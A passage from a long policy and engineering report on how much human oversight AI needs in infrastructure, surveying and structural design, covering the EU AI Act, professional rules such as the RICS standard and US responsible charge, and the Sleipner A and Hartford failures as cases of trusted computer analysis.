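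An EU city could use a tool like CivCheck or PlanAssist without having to comply with Article 14. Because the infrastructure class covers management and operation, AI that detects an overweight lorry on an old bridge would be high-risk, but AI that calculates the strength of a new bridge would not. The Commission's high-risk examples for roads even include a translation tool for transport staff and drivers.

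Part of this has a reasonable explanation. The infrastructure class is aimed at failures that could endanger many people at once and disrupt ordinary life, which a badly designed kitchen extension could not do. The explanation works less well for a stadium or a thirty-storey tower, where national building law and engineers' professional duties protect the public instead. Heritage is a different kind of omission, because the Act is about health, safety and fundamental rights, and the loss of an old window seldom harms any of them.

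### Operational technology and nuclear autonomy levels

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and signals.

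The guidance is voluntary. It advises operators to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether they need AI for a task, test and govern it, and make sure people can oversee it and fall back on other controls. It also advises that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology. The AI Act has no such rule, so a provider could put a language model in charge of the Lyon valves if it met the Act's requirements on accuracy, testing and oversight.

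The advice on language models is based mainly on their reliability, so better models could make it out of date. The advice to keep a fallback should last longer, because even very accurate software stops working if it loses power or an attacker gets in.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, set out five notional levels of AI use in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023). It uses them to anticipate how much scrutiny an application may need.

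| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0, no AI | Nothing |
| 1, insight | Guides or optimises work that does not affect plant safety or control |
| 2, collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, which a person checks and carries out |
| 3, operation | Decides and acts under human oversight |
| 4, fully autonomous | Operates and adapts without relying on human oversight |

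Decision support becomes autonomous decision-making between Levels 2 and 3. If a plant stopped asking an operator to confirm the AI's changes to a cooling pump, the system would move up a level and the plant should expect more questions from the regulator. The same change would not affect the system's classification under the AI Act, because the system would still have the same purpose.

The NRC's levels depend on what the operator officially does, so a system would still appear to be Level 2 if its operator confirmed 300 recommendations a shift without reading them. The AI Act's high-risk class avoids this problem, but it includes both monitors that only raise an alarm and software that shuts a valve. The NRC's levels separate the two, while the Act relies on proportionate oversight to distinguish them.

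### Decisions that leave no time for a person

In a control room, the physics of the network determines how long an operator has to act. Suppose two power lines supply a city on a hot afternoon, and a tree falls on one of them. A protective relay detects the fault, and a circuit-breaker disconnects the line in about a tenth of a second. Nobody approves this, because the fault could start a fire or electrocute somebody before an operator had read the alarm. The remaining line now carries too much current, so it heats up and sags, and it might last fifteen minutes before it has to be switched off too. In that time, AI could propose which districts to disconnect, and the operator could review the proposal and telephone a hospital.

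The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how little time operators can have to act. According to the investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, the system collapsed less than half a minute after the first large losses of generation. Automatic disconnection of customers began but failed to stop the collapse. In the half hour before, operators had calmed two periods of unusual oscillation, but some of the measures they took also raised the voltage, and high voltage then drove the collapse.

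Human approval is worth the wait when checking a proposal prevents more outages than the delay causes, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose AI proposes to cut power to 5,000 homes to save the remaining line, and 4% of such proposals are mistaken. An operator who checks them catches half of the mistakes, which spares an average of 100 homes per proposal (0.04 × 0.5 × 5,000). If the line fails during the check, another 50,000 homes lose power. When a one-minute check carries a 10% chance of failure, the delay cuts off an average of 5,000 homes, far more than the check spares. When the line can safely carry the load for longer and the chance is 0.1%, the average falls to 50 homes, and the check is worth making.

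Response time is therefore a reason not to require human approval in the fastest cases, and more accurate operators would do little to change that. Even if the operator caught every mistake, her check would spare only 200 homes. If a rule required her approval anyway, she would probably click by reflex, and a decision she had no time to make would be recorded under her name.

Existing automatic protection mostly follows fixed limits, and an engineer can test a relay by feeding it a known current and timing the response. A system that has learned from data may respond to combinations of readings that nobody thought to test. The good record of automatic protection is evidence for simple, tested rules more than for fast automatic decisions in general, so it is not enough reason to replace relays with AI. A cautious operator could let AI adjust the network within limits that separate relays enforce,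 so that a bad decision by the AI would trip a breaker instead of melting a cable.

People can still make the important choices in advance. Which districts should lose power first is partly a question of fairness, and a regulator can consult hospitals and residents and settle it months before software has to apply the decision. Traffic control raises the same question, since one of the European Commission's examples of high-risk AI gives some road users priority over others. A more accurate sensor cannot determine whether a bus with forty passengers should hold up a queue of cars. However much the AI improves, fairness will remain a reason for people to set these priorities, but it does not require a person to watch each traffic light.

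### Whether people handle unforeseen conditions better

People who argue for keeping operators in control usually say that something unplanned will eventually happen. In their view, software works from rules or past data and may fail badly in a situation that neither covers, whereas a person can work out what is going on and improvise.

The tsunami of March 2011 destroyed most of the cooling pumps at the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant in Japan and left it with very little usable power. About 200 workers laid roughly nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand in little more than a day, changed their plan as conditions changed, and brought all four reactors to a safe shutdown. No control software of the time could have devised this plan or laid the cable.

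At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, however, the automatic response to an unforeseen condition was right, and the operators overrode it. In 1979 a valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The emergency pumps started automatically. Because of misleading instruments and their training, the operators believed the system held too much water. They cut the flow, and part of the core melted.

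The staff in the two cases had different amounts of time and different quality of information. At Daini they knew what the tsunami had destroyed and had hours to act, while the operators at Three Mile Island had minutes to interpret more than a hundred alarms, and their instruments did not show the water level in the reactor. People probably have an advantage over software in unforeseen conditions when they can find out what has happened, but otherwise they may be no better and can override a protection that is working.

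In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators lose practice when machines do the routine work, yet have to take over in the situations that are too hard for the machine. An operator in Lyon who has not closed a valve by hand for six years may have to do it at night, during a flood, after the AI has failed. The December 2025 guidance raises the same concern about lost skills.

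The case for limits also depends on how AI compares with human operators, and that is changing. A model that can read the manuals, the weather forecast and the maintenance log may recognise an odd combination of faults that no rule covers. This is difficult to test because an exercise can only include surprises that somebody has thought of. The fairest test would give operators and AI the same simulated emergencies, including some with broken sensors, written by people who designed neither the software nor the training.

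Until there are results like that, uncertainty is a reason to keep people who can take over from the AI, since they and the software are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way. This requires regular practice with the AI switched off, controls that work without it, and enough staff on the night shift. Asking operators to approve every routine valve movement would prepare them much less, and might leave them too bored or busy to notice an important one.

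## Professional rules for surveyors and engineers

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out structural design, so the most specific rules on AI in this work come from the professions. Members of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), who inspect, measure and value property, must follow *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), a standard in force since 9 March 2026. American engineers rely mainly on an older rule, *responsible charge*, under which a licensed engineer must directly control and personally supervise the work she seals.

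### When the RICS standard applies

Surveyors do not have to use AI, as Ward (2026) explains in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*. If they do, the standard covers any output with a "material impact" on their service, which depends on whether and how the output can influence that service. AI normally has a material impact when it recommends where to look for a fault in a building, summarises documents for a report or writes much of an opinion, but probably not when it books the appointment.

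A surveyor who decides that an output's impact is material must record that decision and her reasons. She does not have to record a decision that the impact is immaterial, so if that decision is wrong, there may be no record of it.

In RICS standards, "must" marks a mandatory rule and "should" marks best practice, which a surveyor may replace with something at least as good. The rules on AI are all of the "must" kind, but they leave some choices open:

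| Subject | What RICS requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing AI | A written assessment of whether AI is the most appropriate tool | Whether to write a standing policy or assess each use |
| Keeping track | A register of AI systems, and a risk register that staff review every quarter | Whether to use other risk methods as well |
| Buying AI | Written questions to the supplier, including about training data and liability | Whether to buy if the supplier does not answer |
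| Reliability | A written decision about an output, or random samples of high-volume outputs | How many outputs to sample |
| Clients | Written notice before using AI | Whether clients can opt out |

RICS takes its standards into account in disciplinary cases, and expects that courts will probably do so too.

### One defect survey under the standard

Suppose a couple want to buy a brick house from the 1890s. Their surveyor plans to photograph the walls, have AI mark cracks and damp, and use a language model to draft the report. The marked photographs and the draft report both have a material impact.

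Before the surveyor starts, she must tell the couple in writing when and why she will use AI. Her terms must also explain how they can contest its use or seek redress, whether they can opt out, and how far her firm's insurance covers AI, if that information is available. If she wants to upload photographs that reveal private information about the sellers, she needs the sellers' written consent.

The AI marks eleven cracks, none of them on the north wall. The surveyor must now use her knowledge, skills, experience and "professional scepticism" to decide whether the result is reliable. Her written decision has to cover five points:

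1. **Assumptions.** The photographs show all the outside walls.
2. **Concerns.** The AI may have missed cracks on the north wall.
3. **Reasons.** That wall was in deep shade. In separate advice on defect detection, RICS warns that poor lighting, low resolution and hidden views can distort the results.
4. **Remedies.** She can inspect the wall herself.
5. **Conclusion.** The output is usable for the other three walls but not for this one.

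A surveyor inspecting a building for a couple finds a stepped crack behind a drainpipe on the north wall, which could mean the foundations have moved. She must tell the couple in writing that the AI's result for that wall was not usable, and why. A named, qualified surveyor must accept responsibility for using the rest of the AI's results.

The language model then drafts a report that mentions "minor cracking" and leaves out the foundations. RICS cautions that it is not always clear how such a model prioritises information, so the surveyor has to compare the draft with her own notes. If the couple later ask how she used AI, the firm must give them a written account that includes her decisions about reliability.

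The standard helps less if the photographs are clear and the AI still misses the crack. It requires the surveyor to judge the output but does not expressly require her to examine every wall without the AI's help, although other rules on surveys may. She could fill in all five points carefully and still make an error of omission.

### Outputs that nobody checks individually

Suppose a housing association asks a firm to use AI to screen photographs of its flats for damp, and sends an inspector only to the flats that the AI flags. For every other flat, the AI has autonomously decided that no visit is needed.

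RICS allows firms to automate outputs or produce them in high volume without scrutinising each one. Pullinger and Rowlands consider such scrutiny "generally neither necessary nor proportionate". Firms must instead check random samples at regular intervals, and they remain accountable for every output.

The protection this gives depends on the sample size, which the standard does not set. If the AI passes 4,000 flats and is wrong about 40 of them, a random sample of 100 has about a 36% chance of containing none of the 40. A sample of 300 reduces that chance to about 4%. Even when the sample reveals a mistake, the firm still has to find the other flats the AI got wrong. Missing some of these errors may be acceptable when the defect is damp that somebody will notice next winter, but not when it is a balcony coming loose.

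### Responsible charge in the United States

American states license engineers, who seal drawings to take professional responsibility for them. A model law by the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision." *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), adds that the engineer must take an active part from conception to completion. Reviewing finished drawings is not enough if the engineer had no part in the design.

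Responsible charge requires more than final approval. An engineer who studies a finished AI design for a week and finds no faults may still not have been in responsible charge of it, whereas a planning officer who studies a finished PlanAssist draft and then decides has made a human decision.

State boards differ in how strictly they apply professional rules to AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as another software tool. Engineers must review its output and may not use it to work outside their competence. The board saw no need for new rules.

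North Carolina's board asks for more in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), which require the engineer to oversee all the data that goes into the AI and to be able to reproduce the result without any AI program. An engineer could reproduce the calculations for a floor beam with a calculator, and those for a tower with conventional software. She could not use a prediction from a model trained on thousands of buildings if no other method could produce it. The rule gives up some of AI's possible benefits so that an independent check is always available.

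In 2025, NCEES adopted a national position that engineers must independently check AI results before using them. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the position to engineers in January 2026, noting that it was not law in the state.

### The engineering societies and one ethics case

The American Society of Civil Engineers justifies its position in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) on the grounds that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace an engineer's training, experience and judgement. The claim about judgement could become false as AI improves, but greater accuracy would not make AI accountable.

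NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied responsible charge to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion on a hypothetical case. An environmental engineer can no longer rely on a retired mentor to check drafts. The engineer uses unfamiliar AI software to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the infrastructure at the site. The engineer checks the report thoroughly against journal articles but gives the design only a cursory review. The client then finds that the design has misaligned dimensions and lacks safety features that local regulations require.

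The board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical. The engineer had checked the report well enough, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations. Using AI for the design was not unethical in itself, but sealing the design without responsible charge was. The board compared AI to an intern. The engineer should set the constraints, challenge the proposals and understand the results before accepting them.

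The board also found no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, although it favoured openness. RICS makes disclosure compulsory. In *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering*, Naser (2026) gives a reason for the stricter rule. He imagines an owner who converts part of a building to dense storage without knowing that the engineer had used a model that was less reliable for unusual loads. Naser thinks engineers should disclose information that could reasonably change an owner's or a public authority's decision.

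### Structural engineers' institutions

In Britain, the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) recommends that a senior engineer review AI designs to catch errors. Its guide *Implementing AI in structural engineering* notes that many countries require "competent persons" to carry out design, and asks firms whether they still meet that requirement when they use AI.

The Engineering Council and the Royal Academy of Engineering updated their ethical principles for all UK engineers in 2026. IStructE's *Guidance on ethics* (2026) describes a new fifth principle, under which engineers should consider the risks of AI and autonomous technologies and take proportionate precautions where harm could be serious or irreversible. The principle does not require a person to make every decision.

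The US National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA) concludes from its own research that firms should govern their use of AI rather than improvise, emphasising accountability and professional judgement (*Structural Engineering Report Explores the Future of AI Adoption, Workforce and Teams*).

### The accountability argument

Most of these positions rely on some version of the following argument:

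1. When a building injures somebody, someone must answer for the decisions behind it.
2. A machine cannot answer for them, because it cannot hold a licence, lose one or pay damages.
3. A person can fairly answer only for what she controlled.
4. A licensed person must therefore make every decision that affects safety.

The argument would hold even if AI made fewer mistakes than engineers, because the tenants of a collapsed building could still reasonably ask who was responsible.

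But the conclusion goes further than the premises, which support having a licensed person in control of the system but not having that person approve each of its decisions. In Naser's example, sensors monitor the floors of an office building and produce a daily risk score. The engineer sets the score at which everyone must leave, and a lower one at which staff must call her if they are holding an event for more than 300 people. She can control the system and answer for those limits without approving every reading.

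### Whether a signature makes a building safer

An engineer's seal does not make a structure stronger, though it may show an injured tenant whom to sue. In the NSPE case, the engineer sealed the faulty design, and the client found that safety features were missing. Engineers have also trusted computer analysis of structures that later failed, even when the analysis involved no modern AI.

Naser imagines two engineers who use AI to design identical steel connections. One checks the results by hand, sets limits on when to trust the model and records each time she overrides it. The other copies the results from a vendor's website and makes a few spot checks, so a court may see her as merely stamping someone else's plans. Their legal positions differ even though their buildings are equally safe. Because Naser made the designs identical, the example cannot show whether the first engineer's checks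 would usually prevent accidents.

Defenders of the seal can reply that it makes engineers more careful. A board can restrict an engineer's area of practice, order more training or make her retake an examination, according to the North Carolina course *Ethics Program 2026*. The threat of these penalties probably encourages checking when the engineer has the time and information to do it. If a proper check takes forty hours and the fee covers ten, she may turn the job down or sign without a full check.

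Responsible charge partly addresses the objection because it requires the engineer to take part while she can still change the design. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, proposes that complaint investigators also ask whether AI was the right tool and whether the engineer used it properly under professional oversight. This is a better test than checking for a seal, but an investigation that starts with a complaint may come too late to prevent the harm.

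### Whether a firm or software vendor could answer instead

A company usually has more money than an individual engineer, and a software vendor can correct a fault for all its customers at once. If vendors had to compensate people for defective designs even if they had been careful, they would have a strong reason to test their software.

The law already holds companies responsible in some ways. Naser expects a vendor could become a co-defendant if an engineer simply passed on its designs, although the vendor in his example has a contract that limits its liability. Alabama requires engineering firms to have their own authorisation. The Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *The Standard* (2025) explains that each office must also have a resident licensed engineer who directly controls the work.

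A licensed engineer is worth keeping because she could lose her career over a dangerous job. That gives her a personal reason to stop it, though she can do so only if her employer lets her. The threat of damages may be a weaker deterrent, since a company may treat them as a business cost and a small vendor may go bankrupt before paying them.

The engineer responsible for the work does not have to be the one who uses the software. NSPE wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. A licensed developer could then be responsible for software that acts alone within tested limits. This would address most of the accountability argument without requiring someone to approve each decision, but the developer would know little about the particular building. An engineer who has studied the site would still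 be better placed to take responsibility for an unusual design.

### Prevatt's argument about loss of skill

In *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, published in July 2026, Prevatt worries about how the next generation of engineers will gain experience. He believes engineers develop judgement by following projects for years, taking responsibility for them and seeing what happens when site conditions differ from the plans. If firms divide this work into small tasks and give many of them to AI, young engineers will have fewer chances to learn. A firm's drawings may stay good for years even as its engineers understand them less and less.

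Prevatt, who acknowledges using a language model to help develop the article, sees AI as continuing a trend that began with codes and earlier software. He offers no measurements of lost skill. His main example is that American builders still do not routinely protect houses from tornadoes with methods that researchers identified after a 1970 storm in Lubbock, Texas. This shows that a profession can fail to use what it knows, but not that automation makes engineers less skilled.

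The concern is still plausible, and others share it. IStructE warns that firms may deskill graduates by giving AI the tasks graduates used to do, and suggests keeping AI tools from the most junior engineers until they show that they understand the process. Senior engineers told NCSEA that their younger colleagues need a strong command of the fundamentals before relying on AI.

Loss of skill is a better argument for changing how engineers train than for requiring human approval. A graduate who approves fifty AI-designed connections in an afternoon probably learns less than one who designs five and visits the site to see them installed. The argument could also apply to very accurate AI, as long as people still need to recognise its rare mistakes. Firms could test the effect by giving two groups of graduates different access to AI for two years, then asking both to solve the same unfamiliar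 problems without it.

### The case for wider use

In *Democratizing the Future*, published in the same July issue of STRUCTURE magazine, NCSEA president Petruzzi (2026) argues for much wider use of AI. Most structural engineering firms are small or medium-sized, and he fears that only the largest will benefit. He asks everyone from new graduates to senior partners to set aside time to experiment, with younger engineers teaching older ones what the tools can do.

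Sundal, Martin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards AI Adoption in the Structural Engineering Profession* how engineers already use AI to document cracks in bridges and buildings, help check drawings, and write scripts that copy details of roof joists from old drawings into analysis software. The scripts give engineers more time to check whether the roof can carry more weight. If firms use the saved hours this way, AI could give young engineers more practice in judgement.

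In *AI at the Brink of Transforming Structural Engineering*, the design firm NORR challenges the idea that judgement requires a human career. An experienced reviewer can sometimes spot a weak beam without calculating anything because she has seen so many designs. NORR suggests that AI could learn from thousands of times as many designs and might eventually replace the human expert.

This is a serious reply to Prevatt, because no engineer can follow ten thousand buildings. But he values knowledge of how structures age and fail, which drawings do not contain. To learn it, AI would need decades of records of what happened to the buildings, including the cracks, repairs and near misses that owners may prefer to keep private.

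## Two structural failures after trusted computer analysis

Engineers relied on computers to judge the strength of structures long before AI could propose a design. The concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord in 1991, and the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed in 1978. In both cases, engineers had used a computer model that was too simple to show the structure's weakest part.

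### How Sleipner A sank

Sleipner A's base was 110 metres high and had 24 concrete cells, four of which extended upward as shafts to carry the deck. Where the cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular spaces called tricells. These were open at the top, so they filled with seawater as the base was lowered, and the water pressed on their walls from inside.

On 23 August 1991 the builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base to prepare it for its deck. When it was about five metres short of the planned depth, a tricell wall cracked. According to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute flowed into the drilling shaft, far more than the pumps could remove. The base sank in about 18 minutes, and all 22 people on board escaped unhurt. *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total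 loss at about $700 million.

The designers had calculated the forces by *finite element analysis*. The equations for a whole curved platform are too hard to solve directly, so engineers divide it into thousands of small blocks. The software calculates how far the corners of each block move under a load, then estimates the stress inside the block from how its shape changes. Smaller blocks usually give better estimates but take more computing time.

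The force that mattered was shear, which tends to slide one slice of the wall past the next. Under even pressure, shear is zero in the middle of the wall and greatest at its ends. If six equal blocks span the wall, the shear at the centre of an end block is 83% of the maximum. With four blocks it is 75%, so the result depends more on how the software extrapolates to the end of the wall.

Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, reports that the Sleipner team reduced the number of blocks from six to four when it filled in the corners of the tricells. Some blocks were also skewed, which made the estimate worse. The model had 23,000 blocks, but the shear forces it calculated in the area that failed were only 53% of the correct values, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991). SINTEF, the research institute advising the investigation, also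 gives the resulting 47% underestimate. Other accounts put it at 43% or 45%.

A short hand calculation gives the right shear. In NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a study for an association of simulation engineers, the wall is a simple beam five metres long, and each end carries half the load:

shear at each end = pressure × length ÷ 2

Under 65 metres of water, the pressure is about 65 tonnes on each square metre. A strip of wall one metre high therefore carries 325 tonnes, and each end has to resist about 163. An estimate of the force at each end that was 47% too low would be about 86 tonnes. When NAFEMS tried a mesh of distorted blocks like the designers', the error was between 48% and 62%, depending on which part of the wall NAFEMS used for comparison.

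### Why the right forces might not have saved it

The steel inside the wall was also inadequate. Stirrups, steel links that help a wall resist shear, stopped just below where the wall failed. Straight bars with plates on their ends crossed the corner of the tricell, but they were only about a metre long. Collins and colleagues calculated that continuing the stirrups upwards, or making the bars half a metre longer, would have let the tricell withstand the pressure of about 20 more metres of water.

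Either change would probably have kept the base afloat that day, since the wall failed under about 65 metres of water and needed to withstand 70. But with the usual safety factor of 1.5, it should have withstood 105 metres, which neither change alone would have achieved.

The formula for the wall's strength, taken from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, was also wrong. It predicted that the wall would fail under 120 metres of water, almost twice the real figure. Because 120 is more than 105, an engineer who had calculated the shear correctly by hand could still have used this formula and approved the wall. Statoil, the platform's operator, also concluded that correct forces would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

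### Whether the engineers could have noticed

Wackers argues that there was "no error" anyone could have seen at the time. The outside checker, Veritec, had expressed concern about long, narrow blocks. The design team had consultants review the irregular blocks and corrected some, but left those in the tricells. The angles of those blocks were 13 and 26 degrees off square, and the team's handbook accepted up to 45. Engineers also rejected a proposal to put a minimum amount of steel at every level, because it would have added cost and weight and they trusted the software's finding that the steel was unnecessary. In Wackers's view, investigators could identify these choices as errors only because they knew which wall had broken.

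This warning about hindsight is fair but overstated. The beam calculation takes a few lines and does not depend on knowing about the accident. Tricell corners had also cracked on an earlier platform, Statfjord A, so the team had a reason to check them.

The engineers' better defence is that they had to check several thousand places under several hundred combinations of loads. They used the software to find the critical places, which they could then check by hand. Because the computed shear was too low and the computed strength too high, the software did not identify the ends of the tricell walls as critical.

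On the day of the sinking, Norwegian Contractors told Shell that the base of its Draugen platform, then under construction, contained the same error. Shell stopped work for about three months while its own staff and outside experts repeated the analysis. Shell's manager for the base said that from then on it was necessary to test all important conclusions with independent experts.

Statoil needed a replacement for Sleipner quickly, and correcting the software would have taken too long. Engineers designed the new base with methods from the slide-rule era, and most of it had been built before the new computer results were ready.

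### The Hartford roof and its missing braces

The Hartford roof was a *space frame*, two flat grids of steel bars joined by diagonals. It covered 91 by 110 metres and rested on four pylons. The design was unusual and meant to save money, so the engineers used computer analysis that was advanced for its time to verify that it was safe. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) describes what happened next, drawing largely on the 1978 investigation by the engineering firm Lev Zetlin Associates.

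The bars in the top grid were in compression, and a slender bar in compression can buckle sideways, like a ruler pressed at both ends. The load at which an ideal slender bar buckles is proportional to 1/L², where L is the unbraced length. A firm brace at the midpoint halves L and so quadruples that load.

The engineers assumed the bars were braced every 4.57 metres. Along the edges of the roof, the braces were actually 9.14 metres apart, which in the ideal case cuts the bars' strength to a quarter. Inside the roof, diagonals braced the bars at their midpoints, but in only one direction. Many diagonals also joined some distance below the bars, so they acted more like springs than firm supports.

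The computer analysis could not reveal the problem because the model included only the main bars and main diagonals, and applied the roof's weight only at the main joints. The investigators concluded that a model with the smaller members and the loads between the joints would have revealed the instability. They found that the outer bars on the east and west sides were overloaded by 852%, carrying more than nine times the load they should have. The engineers had also estimated the frame's weight at 18 pounds per square foot, when it was actually 23.

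### How people answered the warnings

The roof gave several signs of trouble:

- While the frame was still on the ground, inspectors told the engineers that some joints had sagged too far. Nobody acted.
- Once the frame was in position, it had sagged twice as far as the computer had predicted. The engineers replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected.
- A subcontractor could not fit the supports for the outside panels because the frame had bent so much. The project manager told him to deal with it or be responsible for the delay, so he cut some supports and remade others.
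- In 1974, a year after completion, a citizen reported that the roof was visibly sagging. The engineers and the contractor assured the city that it was safe.

A photograph taken during construction also shows two bars in the top grid clearly bowing. The architect had recommended hiring a structural engineer to oversee the work on site, but the construction manager called this a waste of money and did the inspections himself. The city also did not require the independent peer review it usually wanted for projects of this size.

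The roof fell under heavy snow at 4.19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, a few hours after about 5,000 basketball fans had left. Nobody was hurt. The total load was at most 73 pounds per square foot, and the roof should have been able to carry at least 140.

Other investigators disagreed about what failed first. Loomis and Loomis, another engineering firm, blamed twisting of the bars rather than sideways buckling, but agreed that the design had gross errors. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a faulty weld at the scoreboard. The design engineers disputed the official findings, and the parties settled out of court, so no judge decided which explanation was correct.

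### Which causes were automation bias

| Cause | Sleipner A | Hartford | Automation bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | Too few blocks in the tricell walls, some of them skewed | Braces that did not exist, and no smaller members | No |
| Wrong detailing | Stirrups that stopped too low and corner bars that were too short | Diagonals that joined below the bars they should have braced | Mostly no |
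| Missing independent review | A checker who saw only the documents Statoil selected | No peer review and no structural engineer on site | No, though trust in the computer may have contributed |
| Undue trust in the output | No hand check where the software had found no problem | A prediction that engineers preferred to a measurement | Yes |

The engineers made the modelling mistakes before the computer had produced any output to trust, so those mistakes were not automation bias. The detailing mistakes were ordinary design errors, except for the decision to leave out the minimum steel at Sleipner, which rested partly on confidence in the software.

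The failure to check Sleipner's walls fits the definition of an error of omission. Hartford is closer to an error of commission, since the engineers kept relying on the computer's answer after the roof's behavior had proved inconsistent with it. But they were also defending their own design, which people did before computers too. The project manager's reply about the panels had more to do with the schedule, and the city trusted its engineers rather than a machine.

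Neither accident can show how the same engineers would have behaved without a computer. Controlled experiments on over-reliance are better evidence of that.

### What confidential safety reports say about software and AI

Most modelling errors do not end in a collapse, and some come to light through Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS), a British scheme that publishes engineers' safety concerns anonymously. *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) describes one of several recent reports about computer modelling. In a large house, the upstairs walls did not line up with those below, so a concrete slab had to carry them. The designer modelled the masonry walls as thin concrete ones. The software treated them as stiff beams that helped carry the load, and underestimated how much steel the slab needed. The builder put in less than half the required amount, and the slab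 cracked.

Nobody had checked the results by hand or independently reviewed the model. According to Building Engineer's *Cross Report*, a more realistic model would have represented the walls as a row of columns free to rotate at each end.

Other reports concern different kinds of software error. *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (Institution of Civil Engineers, 2026) describes a calculation error that a building control officer saw repeatedly in 2016 and that was caused by a flaw in the design software. In a 2017 case, drawings generated from a 3D model of an eight-storey building omitted several columns, and nobody noticed before construction. In April 2026, CROSS (2026) reported that a program's database held wrong data for a steel section. Running that program a second time would give the same wrong answer.

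CROSS relies on voluntary reports, so it cannot show how often such errors occur. Livesey's list of recurring themes from more than 1,000 reports includes poor checking and gaps in competence, but not software itself. One reporter, in Building Engineer's *Concern over construction sequence of concrete frame*, blamed a combination of inexperience, weak internal checking and over-reliance on software, which also fits Hartford well.

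CROSS does not appear to have published a report about AI as of early December 2026. Jones (2025), in *Roundtable*, summarises a roundtable that the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) held in June 2025 on AI's safety risks and how it might improve safety. IStructE guidance from the same month warns that language models make arithmetic mistakes, invent formulas and clauses, and sound right when they are wrong. ChatGPT wrote this list of warnings, and the institution checked it. The guidance advises engineers to ask a model how to do a calculation, then work through it themselves.

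The warning about arithmetic is probably out of date, since newer models can pass calculations to ordinary software. Bekele (2026), in the SINTEF post *Can we trust AI with critical engineering calculations?*, asks whether an engineer can trace an AI's mathematics back to a published standard. Tracing would help with an invented clause, but it would not have been enough at Hartford, because an AI could follow the standard perfectly and still assume a brace that was not there.

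### The case for computer analysis

Supporters of computer analysis can cite both failures as evidence for it. After the sinking, Collins and colleagues used a more refined finite element model, which predicted that the tricell would fail under 62 metres of water. It actually failed under 65 metres, while the code's formula gave 120. At Hartford, Loomis and Loomis used a computer to show that 12 to 15 pounds of snow per square foot would bring the roof down, and the snow on the night of the collapse weighed 14 to 19 pounds per square foot.

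Hand calculations also have limits. NAFEMS's simple beam calculation gave the shear exactly, but it overstated the bending in the wall by about 14% and understated the force along it by about 10%, because both depend on how much the corner deforms. No team could have checked thousands of places on Sleipner under hundreds of loads by hand. A hand calculation can also contain the same mistake as the software. According to Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse*, the designer and the program both used an unbraced length of 4.57 metres, so checking the arithmetic would not have caught the error.

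Computer analysis has very likely prevented other failures, but these cases cannot show how many, because nobody investigates a building that stays up. Designers may also use some of the benefit to save material instead of adding safety. Martin and Delatte quote the engineer Henry Petroski, who argued that designers working by hand usually made structures stronger than necessary, while computers let them trim every part until there was little room for error. Sleipner's designers specified outer walls 490 millimetres thick rather than 500, but they had a good reason to save weight, because the base would not float if its walls were too thick.

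A useful check therefore has to differ from the original analysis in the part that might be wrong. Building Engineer's *CROSS UK Report 1301* recommends testing computer models with alternative methods, which can be approximate. The beam formula would have been enough to check Sleipner's shear forces. Checking the wall's strength required a better theory or a physical test, and Norwegian Contractors tested full-scale sections after the accident. At Hartford, a reviewer would have had to compare the model with the drawings and ask what held each bar at its midpoint.

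The check can also use a computer. *Design analysis and code checking of a large reinforced concrete structure* describes finite element modelling to verify the Draugen base, including how accurately engineers could project forces to the critical sections. That projection had gone wrong in Sleipner's tricells. An AI could do some of this checking, provided it built its own model from the drawings instead of starting from the designer's.

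## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

Researchers can test whether engineers like those at Sleipner and Hartford would notice more without a computer by giving two groups the same task and only one group a machine's advice.

### The flight simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map never did.

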